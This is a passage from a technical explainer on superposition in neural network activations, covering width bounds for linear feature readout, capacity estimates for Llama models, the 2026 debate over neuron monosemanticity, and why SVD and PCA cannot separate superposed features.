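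Proving that nearly k² is necessary is harder, because the reading vectors bᵢ can differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the feature directions are all almost parallel to one another, as are the reading vectors, but linear reading still works. They start with nearly orthogonal directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every reading vector. Showing that the feature directions must lie close together is therefore not enough to prove the bound.

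Their proof instead considers the n × n matrix of dot products bᵢ·wⱼ, whose row i shows how the reading of feature i responds to every feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The rank of the matrix, meaning its number of independent rows, is at most d. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If d is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
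2. Draw a graph with a node for each feature and an edge between each such pair. Every group of n/(4k + 1) nodes contains an edge, and Turán's theorem turns this into a minimum number of edges for the whole graph.
3. That minimum is high enough that at least 2k features interfere with the reading of some single feature by more than ε/k each. At least k of them push the reading in the same direction.
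4. Activate those k features and no others. Their interference adds up to more than ε, so the reading fails.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to each reading doesn't avoid the problem. Garg and colleagues proved that nearly the same width is necessary even if the readout only has to decide whether each feature is present. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if an input without the feature gives a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold can classify both correctly. The ReLU helped in the toy models because training minimised the average error, and the inputs on which it failed were rare.

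### Typical inputs need less width

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. For a typical set of k active features, some push a reading up and others push it down, so the total interference grows only as √k.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, made this precise for random directions and a set of active features fixed in advance. If there is no noise, reading every feature with its own direction keeps all the errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

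d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

With 20 of 16,384 features active, an ε of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the required width is about 2,400. A guarantee that covers every input requires a width of 62,000. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and widths up to 512, a normal approximation closely predicted how often reading failed, especially when failures were rare.

This guarantee is weaker than the one Garg and colleagues studied, because some sets of active features may still fail once the directions are fixed. It also assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features are active together. The toy model trained on Wikipedia violates this assumption, and the interference between its related words tends to add up. Vompa acknowledges that real feature directions may not be uniformly spread, and calls the connection to language models speculative.

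Suppose that k = 20 of 16,384 features are active, each with a value of 1, and that their directions are random. We call a feature present if the dot product of its direction with h exceeds a threshold. The interference in each dot product has a standard deviation of about √(k/d), which is 0.16 at width d = 768, so a threshold of 0.5 is 3.1 standard deviations above zero. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 16,364 inactive features exceed it, but that is still about 16 features. The table gives the expected number of errors per input under a normal approximation.

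| Width | Threshold | False alarms | Missed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.015 |
| 768 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 0.003 | under 10⁻⁵ |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | under 10⁻⁸ | under 10⁻¹¹ |

At width 768, a threshold of 0.5 makes nearly half of the detections false. Raising it to 0.7 cuts the errors from 16 per input to fewer than one. Inactive features far outnumber active ones, so the higher threshold reduces errors overall even if it occasionally misses an active feature.

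Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that detection also works well on their benchmark, where an average of 34 features are active, with varying strengths and correlations. They trained linear probes on the 4,096 most frequent features and tuned a separate threshold for each. The probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

### Why linear R² can still be close to zero

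Features that a probe detects almost perfectly can have very low linear R² scores. We can now derive the earlier limit on these scores for uncorrelated features. Rescale every feature to a variance of 1, which doesn't affect R². A linear readout multiplies the feature values by M = BᵀW, where B has the reading vectors as its columns. The total squared error is the sum of the squared differences between M and the n × n identity matrix. M has rank at most d, and for any such matrix this sum is at least n − d. The total variance is n, so

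average R² ≤ 1 − (n − d)/n = d/n.

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the average R² is at most 4.7%, and no choice of directions can raise it.

This is consistent with the finding that one linear map can read exponentially many features, because Garg and colleagues measure the absolute error, on a scale where an active feature can have a value of 1. R² compares the squared error with the feature's variance, which is tiny for a rare feature. In the example, each feature is active on 0.12% of inputs and has a variance of 0.0012. The interference at width 768 has a variance of 0.026, 21 times as large. The plain dot product therefore has an R² of about −20, far worse than always guessing the average, even though its typical error of 0.16 is small next to an active value of 1.

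If the directions are evenly spread, the best linear readout is the same dot product multiplied by d/n. An active feature then gives a reading of about 0.05 instead of 1. This scaling reduces the squared error on the many inactive features, but it doesn't improve detection because the readings stay in the same order. If we instead apply a nonlinear step, replacing unscaled readings above 0.7 with 1 and all others with 0, the average R² rises to about 0.97.

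### Computing new features takes more width

A model also has to use the features it stores. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer computes only as many dot products as it has neurons, so it cannot read exponentially many features one at a time.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks whose inputs and outputs are both in superposition. In their main task, the network computes n new features, each active when two particular input features are both active. They asked how wide the network must be so that, for any list of n such pairs, some choice of parameters computes the corresponding features.

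Their lower bound comes from counting the bits needed to specify which list of pairs the network computes. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so naming one pair takes about 19 bits and naming n pairs takes about 19n. In general, the parameters need on the order of n log n bits, even if the network is allowed to fail on a fixed fraction of test inputs below one half. A fixed number of d × d matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry can hold on the order of d² bits. The width must therefore be at least of order √(n log n), so a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new features. Merely storing n features, with a fixed number active at once, takes a width of order log n.

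Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to this limit. In the simplest version, each new feature gets a random set of neurons, and both of its input features add 1 to every neuron in the set. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a neuron active only if both inputs are present. The sets overlap, so other features cause stray activity, which the network removes by averaging over each set and applying a threshold. Versions of this idea compute any list exactly with order √n·log n neurons, provided that at most two input features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by a further factor of about k·2ᵏ, ignoring logarithmic terms. That factor is about 20 million when k is 20, so the construction is not a realistic design for a language model.

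The lower bound applies to a network that must be able to compute any list in the family. A network built for a single task may need fewer neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* describes a network that computes the combinations of all possible pairs at once with fewer neurons than the bound would suggest. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the bound, because that network's parameters don't have to specify a list.

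It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a series of experiments that began when Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which seemed to show that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the set-up had mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalizes dropping a feature more heavily, the network handled all 100 and used five to seven neurons for each. Training can therefore produce computation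 in superposition, but in this case it depended on the loss.

### Estimating capacity in real models

Guha tried to estimate how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in actual language models. The estimate depends on how much overlap between directions is tolerable in a model. Guha derived this limit from the token embeddings, the vectors a model starts with for each token in its vocabulary. After rescaling them to length one, Guha computed the overlap between every pair and set the limit at the mean overlap plus two standard deviations. The estimate assumes that the same limit applies to features.

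The second ingredient is a packing formula. Guha optimised sets of up to 32,000 directions to make their largest overlap μ as small as possible, and found that the results roughly follow

n = d·exp(dμ²/1.293).

A version with more parameters gives the estimates for individual models.

| Model | Width | Tolerated overlap | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
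| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 6 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

The two 70B models have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million because each estimate depends exponentially on the tolerance. Guha therefore warns against relying on the absolute numbers. The estimates also extrapolate from at most 32,000 optimised directions to millions or more. Many smaller models have no estimate because their embeddings overlap too much for the formula to give a meaningful result.

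The choice of tolerance is a more basic problem. Guha argues that training packs directions much better than chance, because Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while a formula fitted to random directions allows only 277 directions at the model's tolerance. But the formula limits the largest overlap among all pairs, whereas Guha sets the tolerance at two standard deviations above the mean overlap, which many pairs of embeddings exceed. Overlaps between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.016, so Guha's method would give them a tolerance of 0.031 however many there were. That is about half the tolerance of the model's embeddings, so the comparison gives no evidence that the embeddings are packed better than random directions.

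Llama 2 7B may have fewer than 40 million usable features even if that many directions fit. With overlaps of up to 0.0645, eight active features could produce a reading above 0.5 for an absent feature. A simple dot-product readout with that threshold is therefore guaranteed to avoid false alarms only when at most seven features are active.

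## Whether trained transformers use superposition

The premise of the argument against SVD is that a trained transformer represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers can check this in a toy model by counting the features that a readout recovers, but Shi and colleagues point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown. Evidence for superposition in trained transformers therefore comes from properties that researchers chose in advance, or from side effects that superposition should have.

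A transformer may also use superposition in some parts and not in others. Its feed-forward blocks have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so each neuron could represent a single feature while the residual stream still had to represent several features per dimension.

### More tokens than dimensions

The vocabulary provides the simplest case. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. We can define a feature for each token that is 1 when that token is the current one and 0 otherwise. Before the first layer, the activation vector is the current token's embedding, so the embeddings are the feature directions and h = Wf holds exactly. Some of these directions must overlap because there are almost eight times as many of them as dimensions. As long as no two embeddings are identical, a readout that finds the nearest embedding recovers all 32,000 feature values without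 error. These features are therefore in superposition by the definition given earlier.

This result is much weaker than it sounds, because exactly one of these features is active at a time. Two dimensions would be enough for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, since we could place them at different points around a circle and tell them apart with a threshold on the dot product with each token's direction.

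The same vectors may also have a description without superposition. Fifteen yes-or-no properties have 32,768 combinations, so a model could give each token its own pattern of 15 features along 15 orthogonal directions. A May 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* treats composition and superposition as competing strategies. In composition, two tokens' vectors overlap because the tokens share a property, so what the model learns about one can usefully carry over to the other. Overlap from superposition is usually an unwanted side effect of fitting more features into fewer dimensions. Counting tokens doesn't show how much a model uses each strategy.

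### Word vectors as sums of senses

Better evidence would show that one vector stores several things. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, found this in word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that older methods such as word2vec assign to each word. They replaced two unrelated words with a single made-up word throughout a collection of text, then trained the vectors again. The made-up word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. The rarer word's weight shrank only logarithmically as the ratio between the two words' frequencies grew, so even an uncommon sense contributed clearly to the combined vector.

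"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" used sparse dictionary learning to rebuild 300-dimensional word vectors from 2,000 shared directions, with at most five directions per word. Many of the directions matched recognisable topics, and a word with several meanings, such as "tie", used a different direction for each meaning.

So ordinary training on text can produce vectors that are sums of several meanings, and a set of directions larger than the number of dimensions can describe these vectors well. But the researchers chose the number 2,000, so it isn't a count of features. These vectors also aren't transformer activations. The vector for "tie" contains all of the word's senses in the same proportions wherever the word appears, so there is no value that varies with the input for a readout to recover. A transformer revises its vector using the surrounding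 words and could drop the senses that don't apply.

### Compound words and combinations of neurons

Most of the early evidence in transformers came from neurons. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron can also respond to such different inputs because the layer's features are orthogonal but don't line up with individual neurons, or because of accidents of training, so this behavior is weak evidence of how many features the layer represents.

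Gurnee and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained probes to recognise compound words such as "social security" from a layer's neurons, and limited how many neurons each probe could use. In early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated word pairs, while a combination of several neurons picked out the compound much more reliably. We would expect this pattern if the layer stored each compound across several neurons and reused those neurons for other compounds.

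The experiment tested only a short list of compounds and did not show that the layer had more features than neurons. Common word pairs do outnumber the neurons in a layer, which makes it plausible that features share neurons, but a model may ignore most of those pairs. Combinations of neurons can also outperform single neurons without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without it: rotation, features that the model represents nonlinearly, and compositional representations that have no separate feature for the whole. For example, a probe might detect "social security" by adding the activations of a neuron for welfare programmes and a neuron for the second word of a set phrase, in which case the layer would need no feature for the compound itself.

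### The scaling argument

Another line of evidence comes from how prediction error changes with width. In a model of width d, the squared overlap between two random directions is about 1/d on average. If interference causes most of the model's error, the error should therefore fall roughly in proportion to 1/d. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in their toy model above its critical width.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models. They studied the output layer, which scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of h with a vector for that token. Treating tokens as features and these vectors as their directions, they found that the models gave every token a vector of substantial length and that the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted the equation

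loss = L₀ + C/dᵅ,

where L₀ is the part of the loss that width does not affect. The exponent α came out at about 0.91, close to the predicted value of 1.

The measurements of overlap show that the output layer fits a whole vocabulary into far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, but not how many features the middle layers represent. A list of tokens also leaves out almost everything interpretability researchers want to find, such as irony or the topic of a passage.

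The exponent is weaker evidence than the overlaps, because wider models usually also have more layers and far more parameters. If depth grows with the square root of the width d, the number of parameters N grows roughly as d²·⁵. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated that the part of the loss due to limited model size falls roughly as N⁻⁰·³⁴, or d⁻⁰·⁸⁵ under this assumption. Almost any explanation of the parameter law would therefore predict an exponent near 0.9. Separating these explanations would require varying the width while holding the number of parameters and the training data fixed.

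### Circuits made of neurons

The case against superposition became much stronger in 2026, at least for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour, mainly the choice of a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set the rest to their average values.

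About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and averaging out only those 200 removed almost all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the feed-forward block's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons into d coordinates. Circuits built from those coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders.

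In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

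None of this work measures the number of features, and superposition would be hardest to notice on narrow tasks. A neuron that responded to both plural subjects and Korean text would work well in a circuit for English verbs, because its Korean feature would never be active. Researchers have to examine neurons across a wide range of text to find out whether features share them.

### Neurons with one main job

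*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports such an audit. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped to popularise the idea of superposition and now argues that the field misread its main examples. The best known is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects a V shape, which both have. Another neuron detected "iy", then expanded during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this expansion to related meanings recursive generalisation, and contrasts it with superposition, in which meanings share a neuron only because they rarely occur together.

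Each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The 90% figure counts poles, so it is evidence against many unrelated features sharing a pole, but it allows for two unrelated features per neuron. If a neuron's positive values meant "cats" and its negative values meant "happiness", it would count as two clean poles, but its two features would still be in superposition, like the two that shared one axis earlier. If every pole in a layer represented a different feature, the layer would represent twice as many features as it had neurons.

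The figure also depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with the threshold for including weak activations, and calls the audit preliminary. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

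Readers often compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023. The blogger thezvi notes in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and Cammarata now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning. Better tools and a different standard may both have contributed to the increase.

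In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. They grouped each neuron's activations by which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were "genuinely polysemantic". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

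That last result bears on sparsity, which superposition relies on, but it may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, so the larger models were sparser in relative terms, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The experiment didn't test what the neurons mean.

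A stronger test is to examine what neurons write to the residual stream. Each neuron multiplies one fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. If a neuron represented two unrelated features, it would add the same vector for both, and that vector would presumably contain components of each. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

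One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. If this pattern is typical, judging neurons by lists of unrelated inputs has greatly overstated how often they mix features. However, the 1% figure depends on the method's ability to detect the weaker part of a mixture, and a neuron that serves many features may contribute only a little to each.

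### Why clean neurons do not settle the residual stream

Even if nearly every neuron has one main meaning, neurons still have to pass information to later layers through the residual stream, which is much narrower than a layer of neurons. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. If 70% of the neurons in a layer have one main meaning, then 4,480 such neurons write into those 1,600 dimensions.

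The block's update to the stream is

(activation of neuron 1) × (its output vector) + (activation of neuron 2) × (its output vector) + …

This has the same form as Wf, with the neurons' activations as the feature values. Unless almost three neurons on average share each meaning, a single layer adds more distinct features than the residual stream has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so contributions from different layers accumulate in the same space. The more closely each neuron matches a single feature, the more likely features are to overlap in the residual stream.

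Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the feed-forward neurons. Part of the argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved.

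Besides overlap, superposition requires that later layers be able to recover the values, and a rough calculation suggests that they can't recover all of them. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons and a width of 5,376. If it needs 286,000 neurons per token, about 4,600 in each layer are active at once. With random output vectors and activations of similar size, the interference in reading one neuron's value would have a standard deviation of √(4,600/5,376), or 0.93 times the value. Sparse optimisation wouldn't recover them all either, since it requires a width that is some multiple of k·ln(n/k), which is about 7,100 for k = 4,600 active neurons out of n = 21,504.

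Under these assumptions, the stream can't keep a separate, readable copy of every neuron's value. Perhaps only the strongest activations need to be readable, which fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly. Or perhaps many neurons write the same features. In either case, the number of recoverable features is smaller than the number of neurons, and we can't tell from the neurons alone whether it exceeds d.

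Counting what neurons read has a different problem, because a neuron can compute a property that the stream doesn't store as a separate feature. For example, if the stream stores only "French" and "formal", separate neurons can respond to formal French, informal French and formal text in other languages. The layer has then computed three properties from two stored features. So 4,480 meaningful neurons show that a nonlinear readout can obtain 4,480 meaningful values from 1,600 numbers, but not that the stream stores 4,480 features.

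Researchers also can't repeat the neuron audits on the residual stream, because its coordinates aren't natural units to inspect. The coordinates do have some special status in practice, according to a March 2023 entry in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales updates separately for each coordinate. But an effect of the training algorithm would give no reason to expect each coordinate to match a feature, and the much larger circuits that Arora and colleagues found in the block's output suggest that they don't.

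If features overlap in the stream, we should see it in the weights that connect them. We can measure the direct connection between two features by taking the dot product of the vector one writes with the vector the other reads, after applying any matrices in between. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even with a perfect list of features, forcing these connections through a narrow stream would create some useless or harmful ones, which they call interference weights.

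Earlier work at Anthropic found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Overlapping directions would produce such connections, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work had no further evidence that these were interference. The earlier work also took its features from a learned dictionary, so it can't independently establish how many features the model has. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to examine individual interference weights more closely.

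### What a decisive count would require

To confirm the premise directly, researchers would need a list of more than d properties that they can define without looking at the activations. For GPT-2 Small, that means at least 769. Listing that many is manageable, but it is hard to show that they are separate features of the model.

The properties must be able to occur together and vary independently. Otherwise, tokens arranged around a circle, or thousands of combinations of a few stored features, could make the count succeed without superposition. Each property also needs a feature direction. A researcher could test for this by changing only that property in many texts and checking that the activation vector always moves by about the same amount in about the same direction.

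A single fixed readout would then have to recover all the values on new text, where each feature appears at its usual frequency. Tests on balanced samples, in which half the examples contain the feature, can be misleading. A probe with a 5% false-alarm rate looks accurate on such a test, but if the feature is present on one token in a thousand, the probe gives about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

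Even if probes can read the features, that wouldn't show that training put them there. An untrained transformer with random weights also preserves a lot of information about its input, so a probe may recover many properties from it. Repeating the count on an untrained copy would show how much of the result comes from the text alone. Intervening along a random sample of the directions could then show whether the trained model uses them.

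No study described above meets all of these conditions. Finding more than d such features would confirm the premise for that model and layer, but finding fewer would not refute it, because the list might have missed some features. The sceptical case therefore needs an upper limit on the number of features. Linsefors points to one possible source, a method called VPD that splits a model's weights into simpler parts and found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. That limits the number of separate computations VPD can find in those layers, but not the number of features stored in the residual stream.

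## Why singular value decomposition cannot separate superposed features

SVD can return the wrong directions even when a model has only two features. This matters because nobody has yet counted more than d recoverable features in a trained transformer, so an argument against SVD that depended only on that count would be weak.

### From a table of activations to components

Suppose we record one layer's activation vectors for N tokens and stack them as the rows of a matrix H, with N rows and d columns. SVD then chooses unit vectors one at a time:

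1. The first, v₁, is the direction whose squared dot products with all N activation vectors have the largest sum. The square root of that sum is the first singular value, σ₁.
2. The second, v₂, has the largest sum among directions orthogonal to v₁, and gives σ₂.
3. Each later vector is the best one orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After d steps, no orthogonal directions are left.

The standard notation is H = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions, Σ holds the singular values from largest to smallest, and each row of U gives one token's coordinates along the directions, with each coordinate divided by the corresponding singular value.

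Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation vector from every row, then runs SVD on the result. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes this as treating the average as a feature present in every activation. After the subtraction, σⱼ²/N is the variance of the activations along vⱼ. The directions vⱼ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C = HᵀH/N, a d × d table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. PCA computes these directions from C alone, so it cannot distinguish two datasets that have the same covariance matrix.

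In the earlier model of width two, cats lies along (1, 0) and happiness along (0.6, 0.8). If the two features are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), with a variance of 1.6, and its second is (0.45, −0.89), with a variance of 0.4. The first lies halfway between cats and happiness, and the second points along the difference between them. Neither is a feature direction, even though the model has just two features in two dimensions.

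PCA minimises reconstruction error, which is a different problem from separating features. The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that no other m directions reconstruct the centred data with a smaller total squared error than the first m principal directions. In the example, the first component keeps 80% of the variance, while the cat direction or the happiness direction would keep 68%. The first component keeps more because it is a mixture that captures part of both features.

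Keeping all d components gives zero reconstruction error, but so does using any d orthogonal directions, including the original coordinate axes, because every vector is the sum of its projections onto them. Perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence that any of the directions is a feature. Shi and colleagues likewise point out that in dictionary learning generally, accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between different explanations of the same data.

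The argument that SVD misses superposed features has four premises:

1. SVD returns at most d directions.
2. Its directions are orthogonal, while superposed feature directions overlap.
3. The covariance matrix does not determine the feature directions.
4. Variance ranks common or large features above rare ones.

Only the first of these needs a model with more features than dimensions to cause trouble.

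### The limit on the number of directions

When the features are known, we can calculate the largest share that SVD could find. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, so at most 4.7% of them could have their own component. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial activations generated from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so the limit is 3.1%. SVD would reach these limits only if every component matched a feature.

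A single component can cover two features that point in opposite directions, as in the toy models, because a researcher could separate them by the sign of the coordinate. This would double the limits to 9.4% and 6.3% only if all the features on the list came in such pairs.

A more serious objection is that a transformer may have few features. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or just useful. Hänni and colleagues recommend sparse methods if there are more than d features, and SVD and its relatives if there are fewer.

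They also propose experiments to find out which case holds. In one, researchers train a network, reset the weights going into and out of one layer, and retrain only those weights. If SVD finds the same directions both times, that would be evidence that there are few features. In a variant, the retrained layer is wider. If there are few features, its leading directions should match those of the narrower layer.

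Agreement between the two layers would be weak evidence, though, because both process the same inputs. The same mixtures of features might have the most variance in each layer even if both use superposition. Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because the retrained layer could store the same features along different directions. The number of features remains unsettled, so the first premise shows only what SVD would miss if there were many features.

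### Forcing overlapping directions apart

SVD cannot return two overlapping feature directions exactly, because the directions it returns are always orthogonal. How much this matters depends on how many features there are. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.036, so making them orthogonal would move one of them by only about two degrees, which would make little difference.

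The errors accumulate as we add features, because each new direction has to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Suppose that the features have random directions and that each has far more variance than the next. PCA then approximately takes them in order of variance, removing from each direction the part that lies in the space of the earlier ones. The cosine between the m-th feature's direction and its component is about

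√(1 − (m − 1)/d),

where a cosine of 1 means that they match exactly. At width 768, this is 0.93 for the 100th feature, 0.71 for the 384th and 0.30 for the 700th. Most of the damage is done before the number of features reaches the number of dimensions, and under an ordering of variances that suits PCA unusually well.

A component that doesn't match a feature direction can still be useful. If cats have far more variance than happiness in the model of width two, the second component is close to (0, 1). Projecting an activation onto this vector measures happiness without interference from cats, but the model stores happiness along a different direction. Adding (0, 1) to an activation raises the happiness value by 1.25 and lowers the cat value by 0.75, so a researcher who used the component to make a text happier would also make it less about cats.

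Some methods do not require directions to be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorisation, for example, rebuilds the data from directions and coordinates that are all zero or positive. According to Hänni and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues used it in 2021 to find 36 directions in the 256-dimensional activations of AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, including one that tracked the opponent's developed diagonal moves. However, the method needs activations without negative entries, which rules out the residual stream. Adding one more direction can also change all the others, whereas the leading SVD directions stay the same. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows overlapping feature directions and negative entries, but its standard form still returns at most d directions.

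### What the covariance leaves out

If the features are independent and feature i has variance sᵢ, the covariance matrix of the activations is

C = s₁w₁w₁ᵀ + s₂w₂w₂ᵀ + … + sₙwₙwₙᵀ.

PCA has to work backwards from this sum to its parts, and many different sets of parts have the same sum.

The pentagon is the clearest example. Place five features at equal angles in a plane, with directions of length one. The squares of their first coordinates are 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095, which add up to 2.5. The squares of their second coordinates also add up to 2.5, and the products of the two coordinates cancel out. So

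WWᵀ = 2.5·I,

where I is the identity matrix. If the features are independent and all have variance s, then C = 2.5s·I, and the variance is 2.5s along every direction in the plane. No direction is better than any other by PCA's criterion, so any two axes at right angles are a valid answer. On a finite sample, software will return whichever pair happens to have slightly unequal variances, and a second sample would give a different pair.

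The covariance doesn't reveal the number of features either. All the arrangements below give exactly the same matrix, 2.5s·I.

| Features | Arrangement in the plane | Variance of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right angle | 2.5s |
| 3 | Triangle | 1.67s |
| 5 | Pentagon | s |
| 1,000 | Evenly spaced around a circle | 0.005s |

In the pentagon, WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. Shi and colleagues call any such arrangement a tight frame. Tight frames are the arrangements that reach the earlier lower bound on total squared overlap. If a model minimizes this overlap for equally active features, it also makes the covariance useless for finding them.

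The activations contain the missing information. If each of the five features is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, about 77% of the activation vectors are zero, 20% lie at the corners of the pentagon, and about 2% come from several features at once. The five directions would be obvious in a plot of the data, but PCA loses them when it reduces the data to variances.

This problem is general, because a covariance matrix contains too few numbers to determine the superposed features. If we absorb each feature's variance into the length of its vector, describing n features in d dimensions takes nd numbers. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it contains only d(d + 1)/2 different numbers. At width 768 that is 295,296, while 768 features require 589,824 and 16,384 features require 12.6 million. A set of d orthogonal directions with their variances also takes exactly d(d + 1)/2 numbers. PCA can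 therefore give a definite answer only because it assumes the directions are orthogonal, so finding orthogonal components in a model's activations is not evidence that the model's features are orthogonal.

### Uneven variances give definite but wrong answers

Real features are unlikely to be equally active, and the differences sometimes allow PCA to find one. If one feature of the pentagon has more variance than the other four, the first principal component lies exactly along its direction. The second component must be at right angles to the first, so it lies 18 degrees from the nearest feature.

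Now suppose that two neighbouring features, at 0 and 72 degrees, have more variance than the other three. The first component lies halfway between them, at 36 degrees. This is exactly opposite the feature at 216 degrees, so the component lies along that feature's line, even though the two high-variance features determined its direction. A researcher who compared the component with the true feature directions would find a perfect match, apart from the sign, and would wrongly conclude that PCA had found the feature at 216 degrees.

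With many features, the principal components mostly reflect chance differences in how the feature directions are spread. In one version of the data that Korznikov and colleagues generated, all 3,200 features are equally likely to be active, and an average of 20 are active at a time. Because the feature directions are random, the variance along different directions ranges from about 0.7 to 1.4 times the average, so PCA returns a definite set of axes.

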